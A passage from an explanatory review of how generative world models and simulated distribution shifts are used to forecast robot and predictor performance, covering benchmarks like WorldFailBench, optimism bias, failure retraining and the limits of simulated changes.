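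The scoring method is meant to separate the policy's mistakes from the world model's. The vision-language model checks for impossible events mainly in the wrist camera's view, where they are easiest to find, and rates progress from 0 to 5 using the two fixed cameras. A policy that picks up the right object still gets credit if the object then disappears. Using a success-or-failure score instead lowered the rank correlation with RoboArena from 0.970 to 0.922.

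Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to show places where large-scale testing would be difficult, such as a spacecraft, a mine, an operating theatre and a nuclear facility. They kept 746 edited images after checking them by hand. The simulated scores in these places had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking, which the researchers take as a sign that the method could be reliable there. But the RoboArena trials took place in ordinary surroundings, so the result can't show how well a real robot would do in a mine. It shows that the policies' relative performance was about the same in both sets of simulations, which would also happen if the new backgrounds barely affected the simulated robots. Choromanski and colleagues' props provide better evidence about changed conditions because they allowed a real trial of each change.

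### What each method costs and can detect

RoboART probably needs much less computation than generating video. For 100 opening observations from two cameras, with four versions of each image, the editor makes 800 images per condition, or 9,600 for all twelve. The tester can reuse these images for any number of policies on that robot, computing only new embeddings for each policy. Generated video can't be reused this way, because each policy's actions lead to different frames. Jeon and colleagues report using about 100 hours on H100 graphics processors for 4,186 runs, or roughly a minute and a half per run. Choromanski and colleagues give no such figure for their system, but they list faster video generation among the improvements it needs.

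| | RoboART | Rollouts in generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Main preparation | Nominal images and a measured nominal success rate | A world model trained on recordings of similar robots |
| Access to the policy | Internal embeddings | Inputs and outputs |
| Part of the run it covers | First image | Whole run, 8 to 30 seconds in these studies |
| Result | Predicted success rate | Success rate, plus a video of each failure |
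| Main source of error | Unfamiliar images don't always lead to failure | Generated objects may move or react incorrectly |

A company might let an outside auditor send images to a policy and receive actions, but not inspect the policy's embeddings. The auditor could still test the policy in generated video. A laboratory that owns the policy but has few recordings of its robot would find it easier to use RoboART, which relies on a general-purpose image editor.

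RoboART is best suited to visible changes that make the opening image unfamiliar, such as coloured light. It can miss a failure that begins later in a run, such as when the gripper casts a shadow over a small object. Its lighting edits also recolour the scene without moving the shadows as real lamps would. Majumdar and colleagues suggest scoring images from several points in a run, but without a simulation the later images would still come from runs in nominal conditions.

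Generated video can reveal mistakes that develop during a run, such as choosing the wrong object or closing a laptop on scissors. It is less reliable for tasks that depend on exactly how two things touch. Choromanski and colleagues' videos are limited to eight seconds, which excludes tasks with many stages, and they describe consistent video of a minute or more as a goal for future work. Neither method can test an object that looks the same but weighs more, because the opening image doesn't show the added weight.

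The published results don't show which method forecasts failure more accurately. The two studies used different robots, tasks and policies. They also measured accuracy differently: RoboART's 0.8 is a rank correlation over twelve conditions, while the video study's 0.86 is a Pearson correlation over far fewer. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same policy and the same changes before running the real trials. A tester might use both, with RoboART to screen a long list of changes and generated video to show what goes wrong under the worst of them.

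### World models for driving

Driving companies have a stronger reason to use world models, because nobody can safely stage most serious accidents with a real car, but they have published less evidence of how well the simulations match reality.

Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, announced a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with laser light. Engineers can control the simulation by changing the car's own actions, by moving other road users or altering the road and traffic lights, or by describing the time of day, the weather or a whole scene in words. The announcement includes simulations of a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an elephant in the road.

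Waymo can also use a recorded drive to simulate what would have happened if the car had kept going instead of giving way. Older methods reconstruct the recorded scene in three dimensions, and their images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. The world model generates a plausible version of the missing view, so the images stay clear, but they can still be wrong. The outcome also depends on whether the other driver would have braked, which the recording can't show.

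Waymo describes what the system can generate but doesn't report how closely simulated drives match real ones, for example by giving a correlation between simulated and real braking or near misses. Such figures would be hard to obtain for the rarest events. Waymo says the model can simulate situations its cars have never encountered, which means the company has no lidar recordings of its own from those situations to compare with the generated ones. Common conditions such as rain and darkness would be easier to check, because the company's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver.

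Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has released a series of world models. According to its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), GAIA-2 can generate a driving video from scratch, continue an existing one or replace part of a scene. Its successor, GAIA-3, is specifically for evaluating driving systems. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. It can create dangerous versions of a scene and vary how the scene looks. It can also show the scene as it would appear to a different vehicle's sensors, so a company can give two car models the same test even if their cameras are in different places.

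In the launch report, James writes that in early studies, tests in GAIA-3 closely matched real driving results and the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell to a fifth of its earlier level. But the report gives no correlation, error, number of drives or definition of a match. The lower rejection rate is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the videos may have improved or the checks may have let more of them through. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a British government-funded project to validate the use of such world models in safety evaluation.

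## Testing whether a generated world fails where the real one does

Most of the robot studies above compared success rates, but a world model can get the success rate right while getting the failures wrong. Suppose a robot fails 40 of 100 real runs because it can't pick up the smallest block. A world model also produces 40 failures, but in its videos the robot picks up the block and then drops it in the wrong place. An engineer who relied on the videos would collect more examples of placing blocks, and the robot would still fail to pick up the smallest one. The 40 failures could also occur in the wrong scenes, for example with blocks near the robot when the real robot fails with blocks far away.

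Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models for these mistakes in *WorldFailBench*. They ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in the world models and in *reference environments*, whose results they treated as the truth. Two of these environments are conventional physics simulators, RoboTwin (a two-armed robot) and LIBERO (a single arm). The third is a real G1 humanoid robot that sweeps up rubbish and puts clothes in a basket. As a baseline, the researchers ran the policies a second time in both simulators and compared the two sets of runs, because a world model shouldn't be expected to match the reference more closely than the reference matches itself.

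### Causes and stages of failure

Two experts labelled the cause and stage of every failed run, and a third settled their disagreements. In a *planning failure*, the robot goes for the wrong object or takes the steps in the wrong order. In an *execution failure*, it attempts the right step but fails to carry it out. In one example, the reference robot grasped a cloth and dropped it, an execution failure, while the robot in the generated video tried to grasp the basket, a planning failure. Both runs failed, so comparing success rates would count them as agreeing.

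For each of 20 RoboTwin tasks, the researchers measured how well each world model reproduced the differences between five policies. The table shows the average Pearson correlations with the reference.

| | Success rate | Planning failures | Execution failures | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reference runs | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
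| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | 0.35 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | 0.10 | −0.31 | −0.12 |

DW05 is the clearest case of success rates hiding other errors. Its videos were by far the best at showing which policies succeed more often, but they contained almost no information about which policies fail at which stage. The other six models are weaker evidence because they got the success rates wrong too.

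The errors were also large for individual policies. The models' frequencies of planning and execution failures were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points between repeated reference runs. In a task that involved arranging three blocks by size, 66% of the FastWAM policy's reference attempts failed while grasping the smallest block and 16% while placing a block. In DreamDojo's videos, the figures were 6% and 46%. For all five policies, the most common failure was grasping in the reference runs but placing in DreamDojo's videos, so an engineer testing any of them would have reached the same wrong diagnosis.

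On the real humanoid, A2World's accuracy depended heavily on the task. Its videos reproduced some of the differences in where four versions of the policy failed at sweeping (a correlation of 0.47), but almost none of the differences at collecting clothes (0.05). The researchers didn't repeat the real runs, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch is noise.

### The conditions in which success turns into failure

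People who deploy a robot also need to know how far conditions can change before it stops working. To test this, Zhang and colleagues started from simulated scenes in which a policy succeeded and changed the position, orientation or size of one object. On RoboTwin, the steps were 4 cm, 20 degrees or 0.2 times the object's original size. They ran the policy ten times at each step and looked for pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs in each simulator, 20 for each kind of change.

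Because the scores are noisy, some of these pairs will have arisen by chance. The researchers therefore fixed the list of pairs, ran the policy ten more times at every step on it with new random seeds, and used only the new results. They kept every pair, even if the difference had shrunk or reversed. They then ran the same policy ten times in each world model at both steps of each pair.

For a pair of conditions x_i and x_j, let x_i be the one with the higher success rate in the original search. The change in success rate S is

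Δ = S(x_i) − S(x_j),

which the researchers calculated once for the reference (Δ_ref) and once for the world model (Δ_wm). *Order accuracy* is the share of the pairs B for which the two changes have the same sign:

OA = (1/|B|) Σ 1[Δ_ref · Δ_wm > 0],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A world model that predicts no change gets no credit for that pair. *Gap error* is the average difference between the two changes:

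GE = (1/|B|) Σ |Δ_ref − Δ_wm|.

In practice, the researchers average first within each combination of task, policy and scene, so that a scene with many pairs doesn't dominate.

One pair comes from a task in which the robot has to adjust a bottle. With the bottle turned to −60 degrees, a policy called LingBot-VLA-v2 succeeded in all ten reference runs. At −80 degrees, it failed in all ten. The seven world models did this:

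| Prediction for the further 20-degree turn | Number of models | Order correct? | Gap error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success falls by 20 points | 2 (A2World and GE-Sim 2.0) | Yes | 80 points |
| Success stays the same | 1 | No | 100 points |
| Success rises | 4 | No | Over 100 points |

A tester using one of the four models in the last row would have concluded that the policy works better with the bottle at −80 degrees, where it never works. With either of the two models that had the right order, the tester would have found a modest weakness there.

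### Results for all the pairs

This table gives order accuracy followed by gap error in percentage points for the RoboTwin pairs.

| | Position | Orientation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reference runs | 100%, 0.5 | 95%, 1.0 | 100%, 2.0 |
| A2World | 68.5%, 51.5 | 41.0%, 61.9 | 45.5%, 57.6 |
| BWM | 68.5%, 52.9 | 25.6%, 61.4 | 36.4%, 58.9 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 58.3%, 58.7 | 32.1%, 61.7 | 39.4%, 64.8 |
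| Ctrl-World | 61.1%, 45.9 | 35.9%, 71.9 | 75.8%, 50.0 |
| DreamDojo | 60.2%, 50.9 | 32.1%, 67.7 | 36.4%, 63.3 |
| DW05 | 55.6%, 50.3 | 30.8%, 65.8 | 28.8%, 63.6 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 49.1%, 48.1 | 59.0%, 49.2 | 42.4%, 59.1 |

Guessing would score less than 50% here, because ties count as wrong. A world model that ignored the change and showed success half the time in both conditions would get the order right about 41% of the time. If it showed success only a tenth of the time, it would score about 34%, because more pairs would tie. Most of the scores for orientation and size are therefore about what a model that ignored the change would get. The best scores are clearly higher, but each is the highest of seven and comes from only 20 pairs, so some of the difference is probably due to luck.

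No model was best at everything. Ctrl-World had the highest order accuracy for size but did badly on orientation, and GE-Sim 2.0 did the reverse. DW05 best reproduced differences in overall success, so anyone choosing a world model by its success-rate correlation would have picked it. But it was one of the worst for finding the limits of a policy, with the lowest order accuracy for size and the second lowest for position and orientation.

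The predicted changes were also too small in 400 of 420 comparisons (seven models on 60 pairs), or 95.2%. This is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. The repeated reference runs agreed so closely that most conditions must have produced nearly all successes or nearly all failures. When the true change is from 100% to 0%, no prediction can be too large, so every error is an understatement. The gap errors are better evidence because an average miss of 46 to 72 points is serious in either direction.

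On LIBERO, the world models did even worse, with order accuracy between 0% and 17.5%, compared with 85% to 95% for repeated reference runs. They missed at least some changes because they predicted failure everywhere. For example, when the researchers turned a book from 40 to 50 degrees, a policy's reference success rate fell from 100% to 70%, but three of the models predicted 0% at both angles.

All these boundary tests use a conventional simulator as the reference. This made them practical, since one round of ten runs at both ends of 60 pairs requires 1,200 runs from starting positions that can be repeated exactly. The tests also fairly measure whether a world model has learned the environment it is supposed to imitate, because the researchers had trained all the models further on recordings from the same simulator. But they don't show where a physical robot would start to fail, or whether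 a world model trained on real recordings would miss the change by as much.

### Training data made mostly of successes

One proposed explanation for such errors is that world models are trained on few examples of robots failing. Laboratories collect demonstrations to teach robots tasks, so they tend to discard failed attempts. A model trained on the remaining demonstrations may learn that a gripper near a cup usually lifts it.

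Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose the training data contain only one action a = π(x) for each starting scene x. For any predictor f(x, a) of success, there is another one,

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

that ignores the action and fits the training data exactly as well. Training therefore gives the model no reason to learn what a different action would have done. Now add a second action for the same scene, one that fails. A predictor that ignores actions has to give both the same probability of success. The best it can do is 50%, which costs 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, in the usual logarithmic loss. A predictor that uses the action can bring this cost close to zero. The proof shows only that a model could ignore actions without any penalty. Real networks may still learn something about actions from similar scenes.

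Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, measured how often world models do ignore failing actions. They define *optimism bias* as the share of failing actions for which a world model shows success. To produce such actions, they altered successful recordings in six ways:

- weakening the grip by half;
- opening the hand while carrying the object;
- opening it slightly too early;
- shaking the arms during contact;
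- tilting the wrists by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees);
- making the arm overshoot the object.

Some of the models take instructions in words instead of movements, so the researchers described the same mistakes to them in a sentence. Across the 12 model configurations tested, "failure preservation", which is 100% minus the optimism bias, ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%.

Their most relevant result comes from testing DreamDojo before and after further training on successful runs of a particular robot. In the smaller version, the share of ordinary tasks completed in the videos rose from 14% to 92%, while failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. This fits the explanation that training on successes makes a model predict success. In the larger version, however, failure preservation stayed at 12.8% while task completion rose from 18% to 92%.

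The scoring makes these numbers harder to interpret. A vision-language model compares late frames from the ordinary and altered videos and judges whether the object is in the same general place. If it is, the video model counts as optimistic. But before its further training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, so it is very unlikely to have shown success for 87% of the altered actions. In many of those pairs, the robot probably failed in both videos. The score therefore measures whether the outcome stays the same when the action changes, which is a broader problem than optimism.

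Yang and colleagues also assumed that every altered action would fail, and did not run them to check. When Xu and colleagues executed the same six kinds of alteration on a set of LIBERO tasks, 484 of the altered sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. The severity of the alteration mattered a great deal. Weakening the grip caused no failures in 56 attempts at a severity of 0.4, but 40 in 56 at 0.6. The two studies used different robots, so the proportions may differ, but a world model that shows success after a small alteration may well be right.

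### Retraining on failures that really happened

Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, retrains existing world models on the executed sequences. They take a successful demonstration and alter its actions from a chosen moment onward, at several severities, then run every altered sequence in the simulator or on the robot and record what happens. They keep a kind of alteration only if its failure rate never falls as the severity rises. Both the failures and the altered sequences that still succeeded join the original recordings in the training data.

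Their main test used Cosmos Policy, a model that chooses actions, predicts future images and gives each predicted future a value for how well the task is going. The researchers counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They added 242 failures and 580 successes to the training data and tested the model on the 1,680 altered sequences above, which come from other demonstrations. The comparison model had the same amount of further training without the altered sequences. The second-to-last row follows from the reported error rates.

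| | Comparison model | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failing sequences scored as successes | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Successful sequences scored as failures | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Implied success rate (true rate 71%) | 72% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The comparison model predicted the overall success rate almost exactly because its false successes and false failures happened to cancel. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and no change of cut-off would have helped it tell successful sequences from failing ones. CureWM was much better at telling them apart, but its implied success rate was 18 points too low. A tester could correct that by choosing a cut-off below 0.5.

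The improvement varied between training runs, with four retrained models scoring between 30% and 43% of failing sequences as successes. Most of the test demonstrations were also in the original training data, unaltered, so the test is weaker evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar scenes. AUROC also rose on two other groups of LIBERO tasks, from 0.52 to 0.63 and from 0.47 to 0.59, even though the researchers had added no altered sequences from those tasks.

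They also compared their constructed failures with ordinary ones by training one model on 140 failures from a policy's own attempts and another on 140 constructed failures, with everything else matched. The average gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.014 for the first model and 0.124 for the second. This supports the argument about paired actions, because a constructed failure is identical to a success up to the moment of the change. But the test sequences were also constructed failures, which gave the second model an advantage.

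The physical experiment used a different world model, Ctrl-World, and a Franka arm that picks up a cup and moves it. Of 140 altered sequences, 107 failed when the arm ran them. The researchers trained on 90 of the failures and tested on 30 failures from separate demonstrations, in two rounds. They counted a generated video as optimistic if its final images were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. The video was optimistic in 27 of 30 cases for a model trained further only on successes, and in 10 of 30 for CureWM.

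People judged the videos less harshly than the image measure did. For the 15 failures in the first round, a majority of three volunteers judged that the model showed success in 8 cases before the cup-task retraining and in none afterwards. By the image measure, the counts were 13 and 6. A cup-trained model predicted failures with a small cube no better than the comparison model did, so the model may need training on failures from each new task.

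### Why lower optimism can be misleading

A world model can avoid optimism by predicting failure every time. CureWM nearly did this on LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks on which Xu and colleagues tested 359 failing and 331 successful sequences. It scored only 9 of the failing sequences as successes, an optimism rate of 2.5%, but it also scored 329 of the successful ones as failures, a false alarm rate of 99.4%. It was right about 51% of the sequences, slightly less than the 52% it would have got right by always predicting failure.

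Retraining didn't cause this, since the original model had the same optimism rate. But careless retraining can push a model in that direction. When the researchers labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, optimism about the training failures fell to 10%, compared with 17% for the properly labelled version, so the mislabelled version looked better on that measure alone. But its average value for successful actions also fell, to 0.15, and its optimism rate on new sequences was 58%, much worse than CureWM's.

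The same problem affects the highest score in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. WAN 2.1 had a failure preservation of 87.2%, but it completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, so its score may be high partly because its videos often show failure even when the task should succeed. A useful report gives both error rates, or a measure such as AUROC that a model can't improve by predicting failure more often.

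### Teaching plausibility without running the actions

Running hundreds of failing actions takes time and can break things. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this by judging the generated video without running the action. They change where the gripper ends up in a recorded movement, calculate the joint movements needed to get there, and have the world model generate the result. Some errors, such as a cup that rises with a gripper that missed it, are obvious even though nobody knows what would really have happened.

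The researchers had people label such defects in tens of thousands of videos and trained a vision-language model to detect them. They then retrained the world model, using the detector's scores as a reward. In a test with 160 altered movements, three people who didn't know which model had made each video found faulty interactions in 48.1% of the original model's videos and 6.3% of the retrained model's.

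A plausible video may still predict the wrong outcome. It could show the gripper missing the cup, which stays on the table, when the real gripper would have caught the cup's edge. That video would have no visible defect, so the 6.3% doesn't measure how often predicted outcomes are wrong.

In a separate test that does compare outcomes, Li and colleagues recorded the actions of four policies in 240 RoboTwin runs, 96 of which succeeded, and had each world model generate video from those actions. DreamTrue's overall success rate was 0.4 percentage points too high, compared with 5.4 for Ctrl-World. Here too, the total error is small partly because opposite errors cancelled out. DreamTrue showed success in 12 runs that had failed and failure in 11 that had succeeded, compared with 26 and 13 for Ctrl-World. DreamTrue was still more accurate run by run (90% against 84%), but the researchers didn't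 test the version of it from before the reward training, so some or all of the advantage may come from other improvements, such as more careful alignment of the robot's recorded movements with the camera images.

### Too optimistic or too pessimistic

Ctrl-World's success rate in that test was too high, while the Veo simulations of Choromanski and colleagues predicted success rates that were too low. These results are compatible, because a world model can make both kinds of error at once. Let s be the real success rate, m the share of real successes that the model turns into failures, and h the share of real failures that it turns into successes. The predicted success rate is

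s(1 − m) + (1 − s)h.

Suppose, for illustration, that m is 30% and h is 20%:

| Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 25% |

The same model underestimates the success rate of a policy that usually works and overestimates that of one that usually fails. It also predicts a drop of 40 points when the real drop is 80, similar to the understated changes in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It still ranks the conditions correctly as long as m and h are the same in every condition and add up to less than 100%. The many reversed pairs in those tests suggest that the seven models' error rates varied between conditions, although noise from ten runs per condition would also reverse some pairs.

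The studies differ in several ways that could affect m and h. The first is the actions the world model has to simulate. Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues supply actions chosen to fail, so their headline figures mostly reflect false successes. In the Veo study, policies chose their own actions. A good policy succeeds in most of its runs, and the world model can wrongly show any of those runs as a failure, for example by making an object vanish from the gripper.

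It also matters whether the policy reacts to the generated images. Li and colleagues' test used recorded actions, so a blurred or distorted image couldn't change what the robot did. Ctrl-World's success rates in that test had a correlation of 0.86 with the simulator's. The correlation was only 0.17 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the policy chose each action from the generated images. Some of the difference comes from the calculation, since the higher figure pools easy and hard tasks while the lower one compares policies within each task. Both groups used RoboTwin, but they trained their versions of Ctrl-World separately.

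Training data made mostly of successes can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained their models further on expert demonstrations in both simulators, and on LIBERO three of the models still predicted complete failure for a policy that succeeded 70% to 100% of the time. Errors may have built up in the generated images until the policy no longer recognised the scene, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

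The scoring method can also affect the results. Zhang and colleagues' videos are scored under instructions to ignore visual flaws where possible and to count a run as a success if the task is complete at any moment, which favours success. In the cup experiment, one model appeared optimistic in 13 of 15 cases when scored with an image measure, but in 8 when scored by human judges.

Finally, the Veo study averaged over many runs with changes such as a new background or object, while Zhang and colleagues looked for places where a shift of a few centimetres or degrees changes the outcome. A world model could fail to reproduce any of these sharp changes in outcome and still correctly rank a new tablecloth and a new object by how much each lowers performance on average. The Veo model also generated four camera views, while the policies in Zhang and colleagues' tests saw only one. A single view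 may not show whether a gripper has closed around an object or just in front of it.

None of the four newer studies separates these explanations. Zhang and colleagues did not test the Veo model and tested boundaries only in simulators. Xu and colleagues did not test whether their retrained models rank policies more accurately. Neither they nor Li and colleagues measured whether retraining helps a model predict where a change of scene makes a policy fail. A direct test would run one policy on a real robot with an object at closely spaced positions, and run the same policy from the same starting images in a world model, before and after retraining the world model on failures. It would report m and h at each position.

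## What a simulated change cannot reveal

Better training might fix many of the errors described in the previous section, because a generator can in principle learn what happens to a cup when a gripper misses it. But even a perfect generator will give a wrong forecast if the tester simulates one change and a different one happens.

### Five sources of error

Let R̂ be the predictor's average loss over the generated test cases, and R_Q its average loss in the real future conditions. Four distributions lie between these two numbers:

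- C has the real future inputs and the old relation from input to label.
- T has the inputs that the tester asked for and the old relation.
- D has the inputs that the generator actually draws, correctly labelled under the old relation.
- G has the same inputs as D, with the labels that the test uses.

The error in the forecast is then the sum of five gaps:

R_Q − R̂ = (R_Q − R_C) + (R_C − R_T) + (R_T − R_D) + (R_D − R_G) + (R_G − R̂).

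| Gap | Source of error | Do more generated samples reduce it? | Does a better generator reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_Q − R_C | The relation that the tester held fixed also changed | No | No |
| R_C − R_T | The tester chose the wrong change | No | No |
| R_T − R_D | The generator renders the change badly | No | Yes |
| R_D − R_G | Some labels are no longer right | No | Partly |
| R_G − R̂ | The test contains too few samples | Yes | No |

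Gaps with opposite signs can cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

A better generator makes some labels correct, for example by drawing a fox in heavy snow, instead of a white mound, for an image labelled "fox". It helps less when someone edits a patient's blood pressure in a table and keeps the label "healthy", because a real patient with that blood pressure might be ill. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives this difficulty as a reason researchers seldom alter tables the way they alter images. The survey also questions whether changes defined by ready-made attributes, such as weather or region, resemble real changes closely enough.

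Collecting more real records from before the change can improve the generator, but it does not narrow the top two gaps in the table.

### One set of records, two futures

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a certain blood marker. Of those with the marker, 80% are ill, and of those without it, 20% are. A predictor that labels patients "ill" if they have the marker and "healthy" otherwise is right 80% of the time.

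The hospital expects the marker to become more common, so a tester simulates a population in which 90% of patients have it, keeping the relation between marker and illness fixed. The simulated accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8, which is still 80%. But if a new treatment cuts illness among marked patients to 40% at the same time, the real accuracy is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 44%.

| Share of all patients | Old records | Future without the treatment | Future with the treatment |
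|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and ill | 40% | 72% | 36% |
| Marked and healthy | 10% | 18% | 54% |
| Unmarked and ill | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Unmarked and healthy | 40% | 8% | 8% |
| All marked patients | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Predictor's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 44% |

The two futures share the same past, so the old records fit both equally well, and more old records would not help distinguish the futures. A generator trained on the old records could reproduce them perfectly, pass every quality check and still be off by 36 points. Unlabelled records from the new population wouldn't distinguish the futures either, because 90% of patients have the marker in both.

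In this example the simulation gets the trend wrong, although Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that a simulation can still show trends when its absolute estimates are wrong. As the marker becomes more common, the simulated accuracy stays level, but the real accuracy after the treatment arrives falls. It equals 0.8 − 0.4m, where m is the share of patients with the marker.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The paper also introduced average thresholded confidence, the forecasting method that van Breugel and colleagues compared with their own. Even someone who knows exactly the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation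 from input to label.

Two common assumptions, covariate shift and label shift, can give different accuracy estimates from the same data. Suppose another marker is present in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, at a hospital where half the patients are ill. A predictor that follows the marker is right 80% of the time. The share of patients with the marker then rises from 60% to 75%. Under covariate shift, patients with the marker are as likely to be ill as before, and accuracy falls to 78%. Under label shift, the marker is more common because 75% of patients are now ill, and accuracy rises to 85%. Garg and colleagues conclude that any method that is right under one of these assumptions must be wrong under the other, including their own.

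A program that estimates a shift will usually return an answer even when the data contain little information about that shift. In *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, Choi (2026) used old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs to estimate how inputs and outcomes had shifted together, then adjusted a predictor that gives ranges meant to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. In synthetic data that matched the assumptions, with new inputs that were informative about the shift, the adjustment made the ranges about 30% shorter while still containing the answer at close to the chosen rate. When the inputs carried little information about the shift in outcomes, the same adjustment could make the ranges miss the answer much more often. Choi describes telling these cases apart without new labels as an open problem.

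### How often the relation changes

In tabular data, the relation from input to label often changes, at least when people move a predictor to a new place. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied five tables of census, taxi and road-accident data. They found 169 pairs of training and test populations, mostly from different places, where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, they attributed over half of the drop to a change in this relation (the paper's introduction gives 80%). A predictor trained on taxi trips in New York lost 16 points in Bogotá, all of which they attributed to the changed relation.

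The likely reason is that the table is missing columns, such as one for the local economy. Two people with the same age, job and education may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ. The relation between the columns and the outcome may change less over time in one place than it does between places. When Liu and colleagues trained a predictor of public health insurance on 2010 data and tested it on 2017 data, they attributed only 13% of a 6-point drop in performance to a change in this relation. But the online retailer's promotion shows that the relation can change over time too.

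This is less of a problem for photographs, because a picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. Adding snow to a picture of a dog doesn't change the correct label, so tests with generated weather rest on a more plausible assumption than many tests on tabular data do.

### Conditions that the generator has never seen

A generator may combine familiar elements in new ways, such as a school bus in a sandstorm, but a tester can't rely on it to simulate images from a scanner, or under any other condition, missing from its training data. If asked, it will still produce a picture, and nothing in the picture will show that it is a guess. Unlabelled images from a new scanner can show how that scanner changes the images, but not whether the relation between image and disease has changed.

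Tables have the same problem. In the marker example, the hospital could add a column for the new treatment, but every old patient would have "no" in it, so the generator would have no data from which to learn the outcomes of treated patients.

### Changes that don't show in the input

Some changes do not affect the input. Suppose a world model learned from recordings of opaque bottles, 90% of them empty and 10% full. The robot lifts 95% of the empty bottles and 30% of the full ones. The best prediction of its success rate from the picture alone is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%. If the factory starts using only full bottles, the real rate drops to 30%, but the pictures and the prediction stay the same. Only the frequency of a hidden condition has changed, but when the input is only pictures, this looks like concept shift, just as it would if a table were missing the column that recorded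 the condition.

The benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) shows that robot policies can fail under a change that no single camera image would show. It runs policies in the LIBERO simulator under 42 kinds of change, one of which adds a fixed delay or alters how often the robot acts or replans. Under this change, 15 of the 17 policies tested succeeded in 5% of runs or fewer, although most had succeeded in over 80% under nominal conditions. The benchmark doesn't vary mass, friction or stiffness, so it doesn't test the bottle problem.

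### Blind spots in common

A generator and a predictor trained on similar data might also have the same gaps. Suppose that 10% of real scenes are of kinds missing from both training sets, such as an overturned lorry. If the predictor is right in 95% of familiar scenes and 40% of unfamiliar ones, its real accuracy is 89.5%. But if the generator produces only familiar scenes, the simulated test will show 95%. The test overestimates accuracy because the generator leaves out the scenes where the predictor does worst. Leaving out scenes at random would not bias the result in this way.

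This is a conjecture about how such tests might fail, and the problem may not be inevitable. Van Breugel and colleagues' forecasts for British patients were close even though the generator and the predictors had both learned from American patients. However, the few columns of British data may have corrected for some of what the generator lacked.

A direct test would be to train one generator on the predictor's own data and another on data from elsewhere, then compare how many of the predictor's real failures each reproduces.

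### Changes that begin partway through a task

The tests described so far mostly change the scene before the robot starts. In a real warehouse, someone may move the box while the robot is carrying an object towards it. LIBERO-Pro2.0 makes 22 kinds of change before a run begins and 20 during it, such as moving the target, blocking the camera or putting an obstacle in the arm's path.

Changes during a run lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average across the 17 policies. Changes made beforehand lowered it by about 32 points, so a change partway through isn't necessarily worse, although the two lists contain different changes. In matched pairs of changes, the effect of timing on a policy called LingBot-VA depended on what was moved. When the benchmark moved the place where an object had to go, the policy succeeded in 56.7% of runs if the move came before the start, but in only 29.2%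 if it came during the run. When the benchmark moved the camera, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of runs if the move came before the start and 60.8% if it came during the run. Some of the camera movements during a run were temporary, which may explain part of this difference. Even so, a test that changes only the opening scene could be much too pessimistic or much too optimistic about how a policy handles changes during a run.

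The benchmark also tested how five of the policies responded to new information by freezing their camera images just before the change in some runs. With an obstacle in the arm's path, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9% of runs with live images and 50% with frozen ones. Three of the other four policies also did better with frozen images. Seeing the obstacle apparently disrupted their movements more than it helped them steer around it. A tester could look for this in generated video by editing a frame in the middle of a rollout and continuing the rollout from there, but the study with the Veo world model edited only the opening scene.

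Combining changes produced an even larger drop. The five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs with a tighter fit between object and container, and in 87% to 99% with a new object colour. With both changes, they succeeded in 9% to 13%. But the benchmark has eight test tasks, and all five scores are close to one in eight, or 12.5%. The combination may have made seven of the tasks impossible, in which case the scores would be a poor measure of the policies.

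### What expert knowledge can repair

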